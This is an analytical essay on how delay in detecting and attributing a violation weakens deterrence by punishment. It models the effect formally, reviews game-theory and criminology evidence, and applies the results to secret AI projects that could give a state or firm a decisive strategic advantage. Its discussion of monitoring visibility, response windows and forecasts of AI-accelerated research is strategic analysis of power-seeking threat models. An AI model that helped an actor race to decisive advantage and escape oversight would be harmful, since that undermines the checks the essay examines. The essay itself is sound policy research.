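# Attribution Delay and Deterrence Against Actors Seeking Decisive Advantage

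## Deterrence by punishment and the problem of late identification

Attribution delay is the time between the start of a hostile or forbidden act and the moment when someone able to respond knows, confidently enough to act, who is behind it. Deterrence by threatening to retaliate for an attack, or to penalise a breach of a treaty, relies on the would-be offender expecting the penalty to arrive. If nobody notices the act for years, or nobody can tell who did it, the penalty comes late or never. Much of the writing on the subject concerns computer attacks. Advanced artificial intelligence makes the problem worse, because an actor might use the delay to build a system so powerful that the actor no longer had to fear punishment once identified.

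### What a threat of punishment needs

In *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2021 volume on deterrence, Freedman describes deterrence as A persuading B not to take some step by convincing B that the likely losses exceed the expected gains. He traces the idea to criminology and to the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who supposed that criminals could weigh a punishment against the proceeds of a crime. Deterrence by denial lowers B's expected gains by making the act unlikely to succeed, for instance by stationing enough troops on a border to defeat an invasion. Deterrence by punishment leaves the act feasible but raises B's expected losses by threatening a heavy penalty afterwards. Denial does not depend on knowing who the attacker is, because an effective defence works against any attacker. Punishment requires a punisher who can identify the violator and has the means to inflict the penalty,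 and a violator who believes the punisher will inflict it.

A state that threatens punishment must have the means to carry it out when the time comes, which may be well after the threat. Wohlstetter (1959) argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that nuclear deterrence depends on the part of an arsenal that would survive the enemy's first strike. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had shown in the mid-1950s that a well-designed surprise strike might leave the victim unable to retaliate. The superpowers eventually responded by building second-strike forces, carried largely by submarines that an attacker could not reliably find.

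It is harder to convince an aggressor that punishment will follow. Michael Mazarr reports in the same volume that most classic studies find denial more reliable than punishment, partly because an aggressor may expect the defender to hesitate when retaliation would risk escalation.

For most of the Cold War, strategists could assume they would know who had launched an attack. According to Reuters' *Explainer-How the US tracks ballistic missile launches* (2024), American infrared satellites can detect a ballistic missile launch anywhere on Earth within seconds. Exhaust gases vary with the fuel and motor design, which helps analysts identify the missile, and satellites and ground radars together determine its launch angle, speed and landing point. It is harder to tell who owns a missile launched from a submarine, but only nine states have nuclear weapons, so there are few suspects.

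Even so, the time to decide can be short. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, examines the American option of firing land-based missiles before incoming Russian ones destroy them. Confirming the attack and leaving time to launch use up nearly all of the roughly thirty minutes available, so the president has two or three minutes at best to think. This time pressure applies only to weapons that the attack would destroy. A president with submarines at sea can take days to make certain and still retaliate, so nuclear deterrence can tolerate a fair amount of delay.

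Computer attacks rarely allow such quick identification. William Lynn, then US deputy secretary of defense, wrote in *Defending a New Domain* (2010) that a missile "comes with a return address" and a computer virus generally does not. He warned that the forensic work may take months, if it succeeds at all, and concluded that deterring such attacks would have to rest more on denial than on retaliation. In *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017), the political scientist Joseph Nye explains why attackers are hard to identify. Almost anyone can write or buy malicious code. An attacker can route an operation through servers in several countries or hire a proxy, and finding the machine that sent the code does not settle who gave the order. Nye is less pessimistic than Lynn about deterrence, though. An attacker cannot know how good the other side's forensics and intelligence are, so even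 a fair chance of exposure has some deterrent effect.

Secret weapons programmes delay punishment because they are hard to detect, even when their owner is obvious once they are found. Iran procured sensitive nuclear technology without declaring it from the mid-1980s, according to the Washington Institute, an American think tank. Its sites at Natanz and Arak came to light only in 2002, and another at Fordow in 2009, but once they were public, they were clearly Iran's. The dates give only a rough idea of how long Iran stayed hidden, since procurement began long before the sites existed and a government can suspect a programme before anyone exposes it.

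Delay has two different sources. When an unknown actor attacks openly, the victim knows at once that something has happened, because the power is out or the data are gone, and the delay comes from working out who did it. With a hidden project, the delay comes from discovering that it exists. Discovery usually points to the owner, because a large facility is on someone's territory and needs someone's money. Forensics helps identify the attacker, while surveillance and inspection help find the project. Some violations involve both kinds of delay. Lynn describes malicious code that a foreign intelligence agency introduced into American military networks in 2008 on an infected flash drive. The code spread unseen through classified systems, and the victim of such an intrusion has to discover it before starting to trace its source.

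### Punishment that comes late and punishment that cannot come

Punishment can deter less when it comes late. A penalty next month may worry a leader more than one five years away, when the leader may expect to be out of office. The punisher's resolve can also fade as anger cools and new business with the violator becomes worth protecting. Nye writes in a later article, The Strategist's *Deterrence in cyberspace*, that the deterrent effect of punishment is "slowed and blunted" when the victim cannot readily identify the attacker. A punisher can partly compensate by threatening a heavier penalty, at least until the threat becomes too heavy to be believed.

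Delay does a different kind of damage when the violator uses the time to gain a decisive advantage. Freedman notes in passing that A may know B needs deterring and still fail to see what B is up to until too late. Once A has to retrieve a lost position, deterrence "has become irrelevant", and B may now be the one deterring A. A heavier threat does not help here, because A can no longer carry it out. The outcome depends on the residual punishment, meaning the share of the threatened punishment that the punisher can still inflict after the violator has gained its advantage. Lateness is only a nuisance if that share is large, but if it is close to zero, the punisher has to act before the violator gains the advantage.

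Wohlstetter's question about surviving missiles was about how much ability to punish would remain after an enemy strike. A violator could also remove that ability without attacking, by getting far enough ahead.

### Decisive advantage

The usual name for this possibility, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defined it in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that what suffices depends on circumstances, so a technology that would have been enough in the year 1000 might not be enough today. It adds that domination may require much more than the power to destroy, since the dominant party may have to be safe from existing and future attacks.

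For the purposes of deterrence, a violator has a decisive advantage once its lead is large enough that rivals can no longer stop it or seriously punish it, even though it may still be far from ruling the world.

Few technologies offer such a lead. The United States had the only atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, but it did not use them to dominate other countries, and no one knows whether it could have done so had it been ruthless. Advanced AI raises the question again because it could speed up weapons research in general. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, would be a way to "fast-track all future military innovation". They distinguish two tiers of lead. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state subdue its adversaries while leaving their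 nuclear forces intact, for example with a cyberweapon able to wreck a country's infrastructure. A "strategic monopoly" would also upset the nuclear balance, perhaps through sensors that detect submerged submarines, a method of locating every mobile launcher, or effective missile defence.

These examples are presented as conjectures, but several of them target the forces that have made it safe to postpone nuclear retaliation. The lower tier, subnuclear dominance, also poses a problem for deterrence. A state facing it keeps its nuclear weapons, so in principle it can still inflict enormous punishment. But a threat to start a nuclear war over a rival's computing project, years after the fact, might not be believed.

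Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise think that AI progress could enable a decisive military advantage. They add that if states hold each other back by threatening to sabotage AI projects, the arrangement is stable only while they can see those projects well. Barnett and Scher think visibility is probably high as long as frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change.

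### The timeline

This section measures time from the start of the violation. A violation is whatever act the threat is meant to prevent, such as an attack, a secret AI project, or a breach of an agreement. Some violations are breakouts, which are secret or sudden dashes from permitted activity to a forbidden capability. The right-hand column gives invented months for a hidden project that needs two years to succeed.

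| Term | What it measures | Example (months) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection time | From the start of the violation until someone able to respond notices it | 12 |
| Identification time | From then until the responder knows the culprit with enough confidence to act | 2 |
| Attribution delay | Detection time plus identification time | 14 |
| Response time | From confident attribution until the punishment or countermeasure takes effect | 6 |
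| Total delay | Attribution delay plus response time | 20 |
| Time to advantage | From the start of the violation until it yields a decisive advantage | 24 |
| Response window | Time to advantage less identification time and response time | 16 |

The response takes effect in month 20, four months before the project succeeds. The same condition, written as a deadline for detection, is

detection time < time to advantage − identification time − response time.

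The right-hand side is the response window. If detection slips from month 12 to month 17, identification and response, which take eight months, would finish in month 25, after the project ends. A government that looked only at the seven months remaining could miss this. The window can also be negative. If the project needed only seven months, the response would come too late even with detection on the first day, and better surveillance would not help.

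How much confidence a government needs before it responds depends on whom it has to convince. Nye lists three audiences for an attribution: the defending government, the attacker, and the domestic and foreign publics that may need to be persuaded that retaliation is just. When the United States blamed North Korea for the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, it at first avoided fully disclosing how it knew, and many technical experts doubted the claim. The doubts eased after a press leak suggested that American intelligence had access to North Korean networks, which gave away a sensitive source. A government can therefore be privately certain well before it can act with support, and if it needs allies, the delay that matters lasts until it has that support.

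Response time includes the time leaders need to meet, choose a measure and perhaps persuade a coalition to join, as well as the time the measure takes to work. Trade sanctions, for example, may take years to hurt. The appropriate response also changes over time. Before the violator gains its advantage, the responder can still take preventive action to stop the project. Afterwards, it can only impose whatever punishment is still possible.

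### Iklé's question

The American strategist Fred Iklé saw in 1960 that detection was only one step in such a sequence. Diplomats were then negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and the debate focused on whether instruments and inspectors could detect cheating. In a RAND memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter potential violators unless they fear consequences that outweigh their gains. He made the case to a wider public in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?".

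In *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, Roberts (2001) sets out the argument that a country contemplating a violation will study how to escape the penalty as carefully as how to escape notice. It may hope to discourage the injured party from reacting, or to get around or absorb the reaction. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because "memory is so short". He thought economic and political sanctions would impress cautious violators more than adventurous ones, and that the injured country might not want to risk more promising long-term policies over an evasion that had already succeeded.

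That left military measures, where he drew the distinction that has lasted best. Restorative measures return the military situation to what it would have been without the agreement, while punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. Restoration alone deters poorly, since the cheat's position is then "heads you lose, tails we're even". Suppose that successful cheating is worth G, that the chance of detection is p, and that detection merely returns everyone to the start. Cheating then has an expected value of (1 − p)G, which is positive unless detection is certain. With a 90 per cent chance of detection, it is still worth a tenth of G. If detection also brings a penalty P, the expected value becomes negative once pP exceeds (1 − p)G. At 90 per cent, a penalty slightly greater than a ninth of G is enough.

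To punish a violation, the injured country must make what Iklé called a "double sacrifice" by accepting a heavier defence burden and risking increased military competition. He was pessimistic that democracies would do this. Forty years later, Roberts found more tools for punishing violators, including standing treaty bodies and a larger role for the UN Security Council, but also found that many of America's friends no longer trusted its evidence of violations. Permitted work had also become harder to distinguish from forbidden work, especially in biology, where treaties allow defensive research and civilian industry gives many states a latent capability from which to break out.

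In Iklé's gamble, "tails we're even" holds only if the injured country can still catch up after it detects the cheating. That was a reasonable assumption for nuclear tests, because a state that discovered a rival's secret explosions could resume its own, and a few months' head start would not have put the rival too far ahead to catch. But if a project yields a decisive advantage and is detected only after the response window has closed, the cheat wins on tails as well, and neither restoration nor the double sacrifice is still within the injured country's power.

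## Calculating how much a delay takes away from a threat

If success would put a cheat beyond the reach of any response, detection helps only if the injured country can also identify the culprit and respond before the cheat gains the advantage. Iklé's gamble is too simple for this case, because in it the cheat loses whenever the injured country detects the cheating. The calculation should therefore use q, the probability that the total delay is shorter than the time to advantage.

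### The deterrence condition

Let G be the value of the advantage to the violator, and P the harm that the threatened punishment would do, in the same units. Let s be the residual share of punishment, between 0 and 1, and let compliance be worth zero. If the response comes first, the violator suffers P and gains nothing, because the response also stops the project. If the advantage comes first, the violator gains G and suffers only sP. The expected value of the violation is

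(1 − q)(G − sP) − qP,

and the threat deters if this is zero or less, which means

P[q + (1 − q)s] ≥ (1 − q)G.

The term in square brackets is the share of the punishment the violator can expect to suffer, and the right-hand side is its expected gain. When s = 0, the whole condition becomes Iklé's, with q in place of the chance of detection.

Nobody can put a price on a decisive advantage, so it is easier to work with a ratio:

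P/G ≥ (1 − q) / [q + (1 − q)s].

A government can at least ask whether its worst credible punishment would hurt a violator half as much as the advantage is worth, or five times as much.

A small increase in q lowers the required punishment 1/(1 − q)² times as much as an equal increase in s, which is nearly three times as much at q = 0.4. This is because responding in time both punishes the violator and takes away the prize, while a surviving ability to punish still leaves the violator with the prize.

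### A race between two random times

When both sides know every duration, q is either one or zero. In the earlier timeline, the response comes in month 20 of a two-year project, so q is one. If detection took five months longer, the response would come after the project ended, and q would be zero. The lengths of real projects and investigations are uncertain. The simplest way to model this is to assume that both times follow exponential distributions, which means that the chance of the event happening in the next month, if it has not happened yet, never changes.

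Write D for the mean total delay and A for the mean time to advantage, and suppose that the two times are independent. In any short interval the response takes effect with probability proportional to 1/D, and the project succeeds with probability proportional to 1/A. The response therefore wins the race with probability

q = (1/D) / (1/D + 1/A) = A / (A + D).

It follows that (1 − q)/q = D/A. If the advantage wipes out all later punishment, so that s = 0, the threat deters when

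P/G ≥ D/A.

Deterrence requires a punishment half as large as the prize when the delay is half as long as the time to advantage, and three times as large when the delay is three times as long.

An impatient violator is no harder to deter than a patient one if it must wait for the prize as well as the punishment. Suppose the violator discounts at a rate r, so that anything arriving at time t counts for e^(−rt) of its value. The probability density of the response coming first, at time t, is (1/D)e^(−(1/D + 1/A)t), and that of the project coming first is (1/A)e^(−(1/D + 1/A)t). Discounting these and integrating over all t gives an expected punishment of P(1/D)/(1/D + 1/A + r) and an expected gain of G(1/A)/(1/D + 1/A + r). The denominators are identical, so r cancels and the condition is still P/G ≥ D/A. If the violator received its prize immediately, like a thief who has the money tonight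 and faces trial next year, it would discount only the punishment, and impatience would make it harder to deter.

### A worked example

If a project's mean time to advantage is 12 months and the mean total delay is 6 months, q is 12/18, or 0.67, and a punishment worth half the prize is enough to deter the actor.

Now suppose that those random 6 months cover only detection, and that naming the culprit and responding always take another 6 months. For the response to arrive in time, the project must not succeed during the fixed 6 months, which has a probability of e^(−6/12) = 0.61, and the random delay must also end before the project succeeds, as before. Multiplying the two probabilities gives q = 0.40, which triples the required punishment to about 1.5 times the prize. If a fifth of the punishment could still be imposed after the actor gains the advantage, the required punishment falls to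 about 1.1 times the prize.

| Case (mean time to advantage 12 months) | q | s | Required P/G |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random total delay, mean 6 months | 0.67 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Random detection, mean 6 months, plus a fixed 6 months | 0.40 | 0 | 1.5 |
| The same, with a fifth of the punishment surviving | 0.40 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Random total delay, mean 24 months | 0.33 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Response never in time, a fifth of the punishment surviving | 0 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
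| Response never in time, no punishment surviving | 0 | 0 | No amount is enough |

In the second row, the punishment must be 1.5 times the prize. The simple ratio D/A would give a punishment only equal to the prize, because the mean total delay and the mean time to advantage are both 12 months. An entirely random delay is sometimes short enough for the response to come before even a quick project succeeds, but a fixed period for identification and response rules out such short delays.

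A violator that discounts the future at 10 per cent a year, compounded continuously, treats a punishment that arrives in full but two years late as e^(−0.2), or 0.82, times as severe as an immediate one. The delay weakens the threat by about 18 per cent, and the punisher can make up the loss by threatening a punishment about 22 per cent larger. In the race, by contrast, lengthening the mean delay from six months to two years quadruples the required punishment. Discounting alone would have the same effect over those eighteen months only if the violator discounted the future at more than 90 per cent a year.

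### When the violator knows how long the project will take

The exponential assumption is strange for a large engineering project, since it allows the work to succeed on the first day or drag on for years. If the project instead takes exactly 12 months, while detection remains random with a mean of 6, and identification and response take 6 months, then detection must come in the first 6 months. The chance of that is 1 − e^(−1) = 0.63, so the required P/G is about 0.6. That is much better for the punisher than the 1.5 required under the exponential assumption, because the project can no longer succeed early by luck.

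If identification and response take 11 months, the window for detection narrows to the first month, q falls to 0.15, and the required punishment rises to five and a half times the prize. At 12 months q is zero, so a ministry that took one more month to decide would make the threat empty. Gan's model of a pause in AI development, in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), has the same structure, because the monitoring needed to deter a secret breakout is inversely proportional to the response window.

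### Why a heavier threat stops helping

P drops out of the calculation when q and s are both zero. The violation is then worth exactly G to the violator, whether the threat is a fine or the destruction of a capital city, because the violator expects no punishment.

When q is close to zero, more severe punishment helps in principle, but it has to be absurdly large. If q is 0.05 and none of the punishment survives the advantage (s = 0), it has to be 19 times the prize. Since the prize is something like military supremacy, it is hard to think of a believable punishment that large. It makes more sense to fix P at the worst believable level and calculate the q required, which is q ≥ 1/(1 + P/G) when s = 0. If the worst believable threat is worth half the prize, q must be at least two-thirds. In the exponential case, this means a mean total delay no longer than half the mean time to advantage.

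The alternative is to raise s, the residual share. For a state facing a nuclear-armed punisher, s depends largely on whether the retaliatory force would survive once the violator had its advantage, and on whether the punisher would still dare to use it. If s were one, a late response could inflict nearly as much harm as a prompt one, but the violator would still sometimes keep what it had gained.

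Three assumptions in the formula are questionable. One is that compliance is worth zero. A government that expects its rival to cheat may think complying means losing. If it puts that loss at half of G, the required punishment in the table's first row rises from 0.5 to 1.25 times the prize. Deterring that government then requires some reassurance about its rival as well as a threat.

The calculation also assumes that someone always notices the project eventually. If there is a 30 per cent chance that it stays hidden for good, q in the first row drops from 0.67 to 0.47, and the required ratio more than doubles, to about 1.1.

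The formula also treats q as a fact, but the violator acts on its own estimate. Suppose the developers expect to finish in four months on average and the truth is twelve. Facing a six-month mean delay, they put q at 0.4, so deterring them takes a threat three times as heavy as the true figures would suggest. The punisher may then end up punishing a project that was never going to succeed in time. If the violator instead overestimates the other side's investigators, a lighter threat is enough to deter it. Nye saw this benefit in the attacker's uncertainty about the defender's forensics.

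### Late observation in repeated games

Game theorists have studied threats that take effect late, and most of their results are reassuring. Their usual model is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by cheating whatever the other does. Players who meet only once will therefore cheat, even though both would do better if both cooperated.

Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, credit the mathematician John Nash with working out how repeating the game changes it. If the number of rounds is fixed, both players cheat throughout. Nothing can follow the last round, so both cheat in it, which leaves nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and so on back to the start. If the game has no end, patient players can sustain cooperation, for instance with a "grim trigger" strategy, which means cooperating until the other side cheats and never again after that.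 But under a family of results known as the folk theorem, patient players may just as easily settle into permanent cheating.

A lag in observation fits into this model without much difficulty. Suppose a cheat gains g in every round until the other side reacts, then loses ℓ in every round after that, compared with cooperating. Let δ be the discount factor, the weight that a player gives to the next round relative to this one, and let news of cheating take K rounds to arrive. The cheat enjoys K + 1 good rounds before the punishment starts, and adding up the two streams shows that cheating does not pay if

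δ^(K+1) ≥ g / (g + ℓ).

When g equals ℓ, the right-hand side is one half. If rounds are months and there is no lag, a player has to value next month at half of this month or more. With an 11-month lag, that minimum rises to 0.944. Someone who discounts at 10 per cent a year meets this requirement, with a monthly factor of about 0.992, and would be deterred by a permanent loss of cooperation even if cheating went unnoticed for nearly seven years.

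Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2011), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, prove a much more general version by splitting one game into several. For example, two firms that deal with each other daily, and learn of any cheating within six days, can treat their Mondays as one game, their Tuesdays as another, and so on through the week. By each Monday, both firms know everything that happened on the last one, so they can respond exactly as they would without a lag. The only difference is that the next round of each game is now a week away, which requires more patience. So if news always arrives within a fixed time, sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that they could sustain with immediate information.

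Fudenberg and colleagues then drop the fixed limit and allow a small chance that the news never arrives. This requires stronger assumptions: either there are only two players, whose observations are almost perfectly accurate when they arrive, or the players can communicate every round. The players' patience also matters. *Delayed perfect monitoring in repeated games* (2013) confirms that the folk theorem still holds under fixed delays, but gives an example in which a delay shrinks the set of outcomes that players with certain discount factors can sustain.

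Delay can even help cooperation. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, compare the effects of a lower interest rate, shorter rounds and quicker reporting of evidence. When partners observe each other perfectly, all three have the same effect. When the evidence is noisy, their effects differ, and quicker reporting can make cooperation harder to sustain. Suppose an honest partner gets a bad monthly report one time in ten, through bad luck. If partners punish every bad report, there is a 72 per cent chance of at least one undeserved punishment within a year. If they open the reports quarterly and punish only when all three are bad, the chance falls below half a per cent. The punishment then has to be heavy, because cheats will often escape it too, and partners can punish each other heavily only if they have a valuable future together to lose.

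A decisive violation destroys that shared future. A discount factor can represent impatience or the chance that the relationship survives another round. Under the second reading, δ^(K+1) is the chance that the two sides are still dealing with each other when the punishment begins. It corresponds to q, and the inequality above is the deterrence condition with s = 0. The theorems let δ approach one, which makes the future long enough to outweigh any temporary gain. But a violator racing for a decisive advantage ends the game by succeeding, however patient it is. In the exponential race, patience dropped out of the condition.

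Splitting the week into seven daily games does not strengthen deterrence either, because a firm that cheats on Monday and owns its rival by Thursday need not fear that rival's retaliation the following Monday.

Some of the theory covers games in which the situation changes during play. Fudenberg and colleagues mention extensions of the folk theorem to "recurrent" games of this kind, in which play can keep returning to earlier situations, but play does not return from a decisive advantage. *Games with Delays. A Frankenstein Approach* (2015) handles the case where the situation changes before the news arrives, by scheduling the delayed responses more carefully so that they still fit together. However, it evaluates outcomes in a way that ignores what happens in any finite opening stretch of play, which is reasonable when an early loss is temporary but not when it is permanent.

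The repeated-game results remain a good guide to violations after which both sides keep dealing with each other. A state that steals commercial secrets will still need trading partners in five years, and a company that skips a required safety test will still need licences. Late punishment can work in these cases if the punisher remains willing to carry it out.

### Does swift punishment deter better?

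A separate question, which researchers can test, is whether delay weakens a punishment that is still certain to hurt when it arrives. The Italian jurist Cesare Beccaria argued in 1764 that a quick punishment works better because it ties the crime and the penalty together in people's minds. Economists usually add that offenders discount the future. There is also a respectable argument that delay may add to a punishment, because waiting for it is unpleasant. Jaynes and Wilson (2022) suggest in *Dreading delayed punishment* that people prefer to get a sanction over with, and they tested this idea by giving young adults descriptions of different sentences.

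Most scholars of crime agree with Beccaria that swift punishment helps deter, but on thin evidence. Dušek and Traxler (2024), in *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, surveyed researchers who had published in leading economics and criminology journals. Of those who replied, 48 per cent thought swiftness played a major part in deterrence and another 24 per cent thought it played at least a minor one. But 35 per cent knew of no evidence on whether swiftness deters, and another 22 per cent called the evidence scarce.

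Reviewers disagree about how the speed of punishment ranks against its likelihood and severity. In a review published by NSI (2025), an American research company, the psychologist Tom Tyler puts likelihood first, speed second and severity last. The Danish criminologist Lars Højsgaard Andersen, in *Court Delays and Criminal Recidivism* (2023), reads the main evidence as placing speed last. Part of the difficulty is that few studies include speed, as Abramovaite, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues note of empirical work on crime in *Classical deterrence theory revisited*.

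Critics of swiftness most often cite Nagin and Pogarsky (2001), *Integrating Celerity, Impulsivity, and Extralegal Sanction Threats*, which surveyed 252 students at the University of Arizona about drinking and driving. The certainty and severity of punishment predicted offending, but its swiftness did not. Certainty was by far the more robust predictor. Students' answers about drink-driving can differ considerably from what people actually do, so studies of behaviour are also useful.

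#### Evidence from courts and speed cameras

Court reforms provide natural experiments, though messy ones. Denmark merged its 54 police districts into 12 and its 82 courts into 24 from January 2007. This caused a backlog, and the average time from charge to judgment rose from about 6 months to about 10 by early 2008. Andersen compared people charged before, during and after the change, following them for five years. The share convicted of a new crime was the same across the groups, but those who reoffended had more convictions if their cases had been slow. Offending was also lower than usual while people waited for judgment, and rose afterwards.

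In the Czech Republic, a fast-track procedure for petty offences spread unevenly across districts. *Time to punishment* (Dusek, 2015) used this variation to test whether the procedure affected crime rates, and found weak effects on burglary and embezzlement. Even these effects are hard to attribute to speed, because the reform not only shortened the police and prosecution stage by 27 days but also raised the chance of a charge by 6 percentage points (Dušek, *The Effects of a Simpler Criminal Procedure on Criminal Case Outcomes*).

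The same problem affects the best-known American programme, Hawaii's HOPE scheme, which promptly gave offenders on probation a few days in jail for each failed drug test or missed appointment. Dušek and Traxler point out that the scheme changed the certainty and severity of punishment along with its speed, though many people took its encouraging early results as proof that swiftness works. Andersen reports that a later evaluation at several sites found the scheme probably did little to reduce reoffending.

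Speeding tickets allow a cleaner comparison. Dušek and Traxler worked with a Czech town near Prague whose cameras record every passing car. When the system started, missing approvals and a staff shortage delayed some tickets by as long as three months, for reasons unrelated to the drivers. Later, the researchers changed the town's software to assign another 11,250 tickets at random to go out either within four days or after a longer wait, typically two to four weeks.

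Getting a ticket reduced the likelihood of speeding by 34 to 44 per cent, and the effect lasted. The delay made no detectable difference to this effect, either in the backlog or in the randomised period. An earlier analysis co-written by Dušek reported effects more than twice as large for tickets that arrived within a month, but the later work deserves more weight because it used random assignment.

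Delay did reduce the share of drivers who paid on time, by 7 to 9 per cent when the ticket went out four or more weeks late. Dušek and Traxler suggest that drivers who get a late ticket expect the authority to be slow to enforce payment too. As for speeding itself, drivers already learn from the ticket that the cameras work, and its date adds little.

#### A laboratory experiment

*Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* (Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues, 2020) separated the delay in learning whether one will be punished from the delay in the punishment itself. Court records do not distinguish the two. In each of 28 rounds, 296 people guessed which card a computer had drawn from a deck of 32. In four of the rounds, they could cheat by looking at the card. Cheats had a 25 per cent chance of being caught, fined and suspended for a round. Cheating still earned more on average, about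 6.5 units a round against 4.2 for honest guessing.

When players who cheated learned immediately whether they would be punished and any penalty came in the next round, players took 38.2 per cent of their chances to cheat. Delaying only the penalty by two rounds raised that to 53.2 per cent, and delaying only the news raised it to 50.4 per cent. With both delayed, the rate was 37.5 per cent. Discounting of future penalties cannot explain this last figure, since it predicts that the longest delay deters least. Dread of an unresolved threat might explain it, but then delaying the news alone should also have reduced cheating. The difference between the 50.4 per cent and the two low figures is only marginally significant.

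The whole session lasted about 45 minutes, so the delays were a few minutes long, and everyone collected their money at the end. The players' choices therefore did not come from the ordinary discounting that people apply to a fine due next year.

### How far the evidence reaches states and firms

In all these studies, the delayed punishment could still be inflicted in full. A driver who gets a ticket after three months, for example, can still be fined. In the formula's terms, the researchers varied the delay while s stayed close to one, so their results bear on the 18 per cent that discounting might take from a threat, but not on q. They give some reason to think that even 18 per cent is too high for many offenders. Cambridge University Press' *Getting Deterrence Right* (2025) argues that most deterrence research ignores how certainty, severity and swiftness interact. That interaction is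 central in a race for an advantage, because a longer delay makes punishment less certain.

Andersen's court study and the speeding-ticket study also follow people already caught, and measure whether a punishment or a slow trial changes what they do next. A state weighing a secret project has usually had no such experience, and after a decisive success there would be no second offence to deter. Nagin and Pogarsky's survey is closer to the state's situation because it concerns how people respond to the prospect of punishment, but the offence is drink-driving and the respondents are students.

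The finding about payment may generalize better than the finding about speeding. Firms and governments watch how quickly an inspectorate handles small breaches, and may reasonably infer from delays that it would also be slow to handle a large one. In that case, a regulator that takes two years to respond to a missing safety report lowers the q that other companies assume, even if the eventual fine is as heavy as promised.

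Andersen's observation that offending drops while a case is pending is a more doubtful guide. A person awaiting judgment has reasons to behave, including police attention, but a government that learns it is under suspicion has a reason to hurry if it believes it is eight months from a decisive advantage.

The card game's findings about dread are also hard to apply to governments and companies. A head of government may lose sleep over a coming exposure, and a company under investigation may pay more to borrow, but neither effect has been measured in a similar way. Delay might instead change the size of the punishment. The Association for Psychological Science's *Doing Time* describes experiments in which onlookers favoured longer sentences and larger fines the longer a wrongdoer had gone unpunished, unless they heard that the judge had already allowed for the delay. If voters feel the same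 way about a foreign government, P could grow with time and offset some of the fading resolve that worries strategists. However, voters facing a stronger adversary would have something to lose by being harsh, unlike the onlookers in those experiments.

Firms are easier to punish than states in some ways and harder in others. A company normally remains within reach of the courts, so s starts high, and only an extraordinary advantage would bring it near zero. But a company cannot lose more than it owns, which limits P, and the executives who approved the violation may have sold their shares and left before the company is fined. A five-year delay can let them escape the penalty, even though the company, discounting at 10 per cent a year, still weighs the fine at about 60 per cent of its full value.

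## Estimating how soon a violator could gain a decisive advantage

The chance of responding in time depends partly on how long the violator needs to gain its advantage. No AI project has yet gained such an advantage, so an analyst has to add up estimates for three stages. The violator first develops AI that can automate AI research, then uses it to develop much stronger AI, and finally turns the stronger AI into military or economic power that rivals cannot counter. The first two stages are mostly software work on chips the violator already has, although each new model takes time to train. The last stage usually needs factories, field tests and deployment, which are slower and easier to see, though cyberattacks are the main exception.

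The violator's starting point matters as much as its speed. It begins with whatever models, chips and methods the agreement allowed it to have. The first stage might take a few months if the agreement had stopped AI development just short of automating research, but it could take years if development had stopped in 2023.

### From a secret start to automated AI research

The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, marks the end of this stage with what it calls a Superhuman AI Researcher. A company has one when it would rather rely on AI with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) forecasts that this will probably happen in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Its main model, limited to the runs that fit the latest evidence on the pace of progress, gave a median of February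 2027. Extending the recent trend in AI's research judgement gave July or September, and extending Anthropic's figures on the automation of its own research gave late 2027. The latest date, mid-2028, came from extending staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work. These dates are three to about twenty months after November 2026, when the update was written.

The group's forecasts have changed a lot in a short time. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for automating coding, a lesser milestone, from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4 per cent chance that by November AI would be speeding up progress as much as the group now thinks it is.

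They changed their minds mainly because of one study of one company, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff at METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they concluded that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate from the main benchmark was 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing that benchmark gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

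This uncertainty makes a large difference to the estimated time to advantage. Research that takes 24 months at the old pace would take 12 months at twice that pace, 17 months at 1.4 times and 22 months at 1.1 times.

AI does not account for all of the acceleration either. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggested that an earlier jump might have occurred because Anthropic had been lagging and caught up, or because it used an unusually large amount of computing power in one training run, which it could not keep repeating. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April, but traced it to reasoning models, a change of technique. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain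 what they saw. They tentatively put AI's share of the current acceleration at about 80 per cent and found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it increasing over the next year. Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

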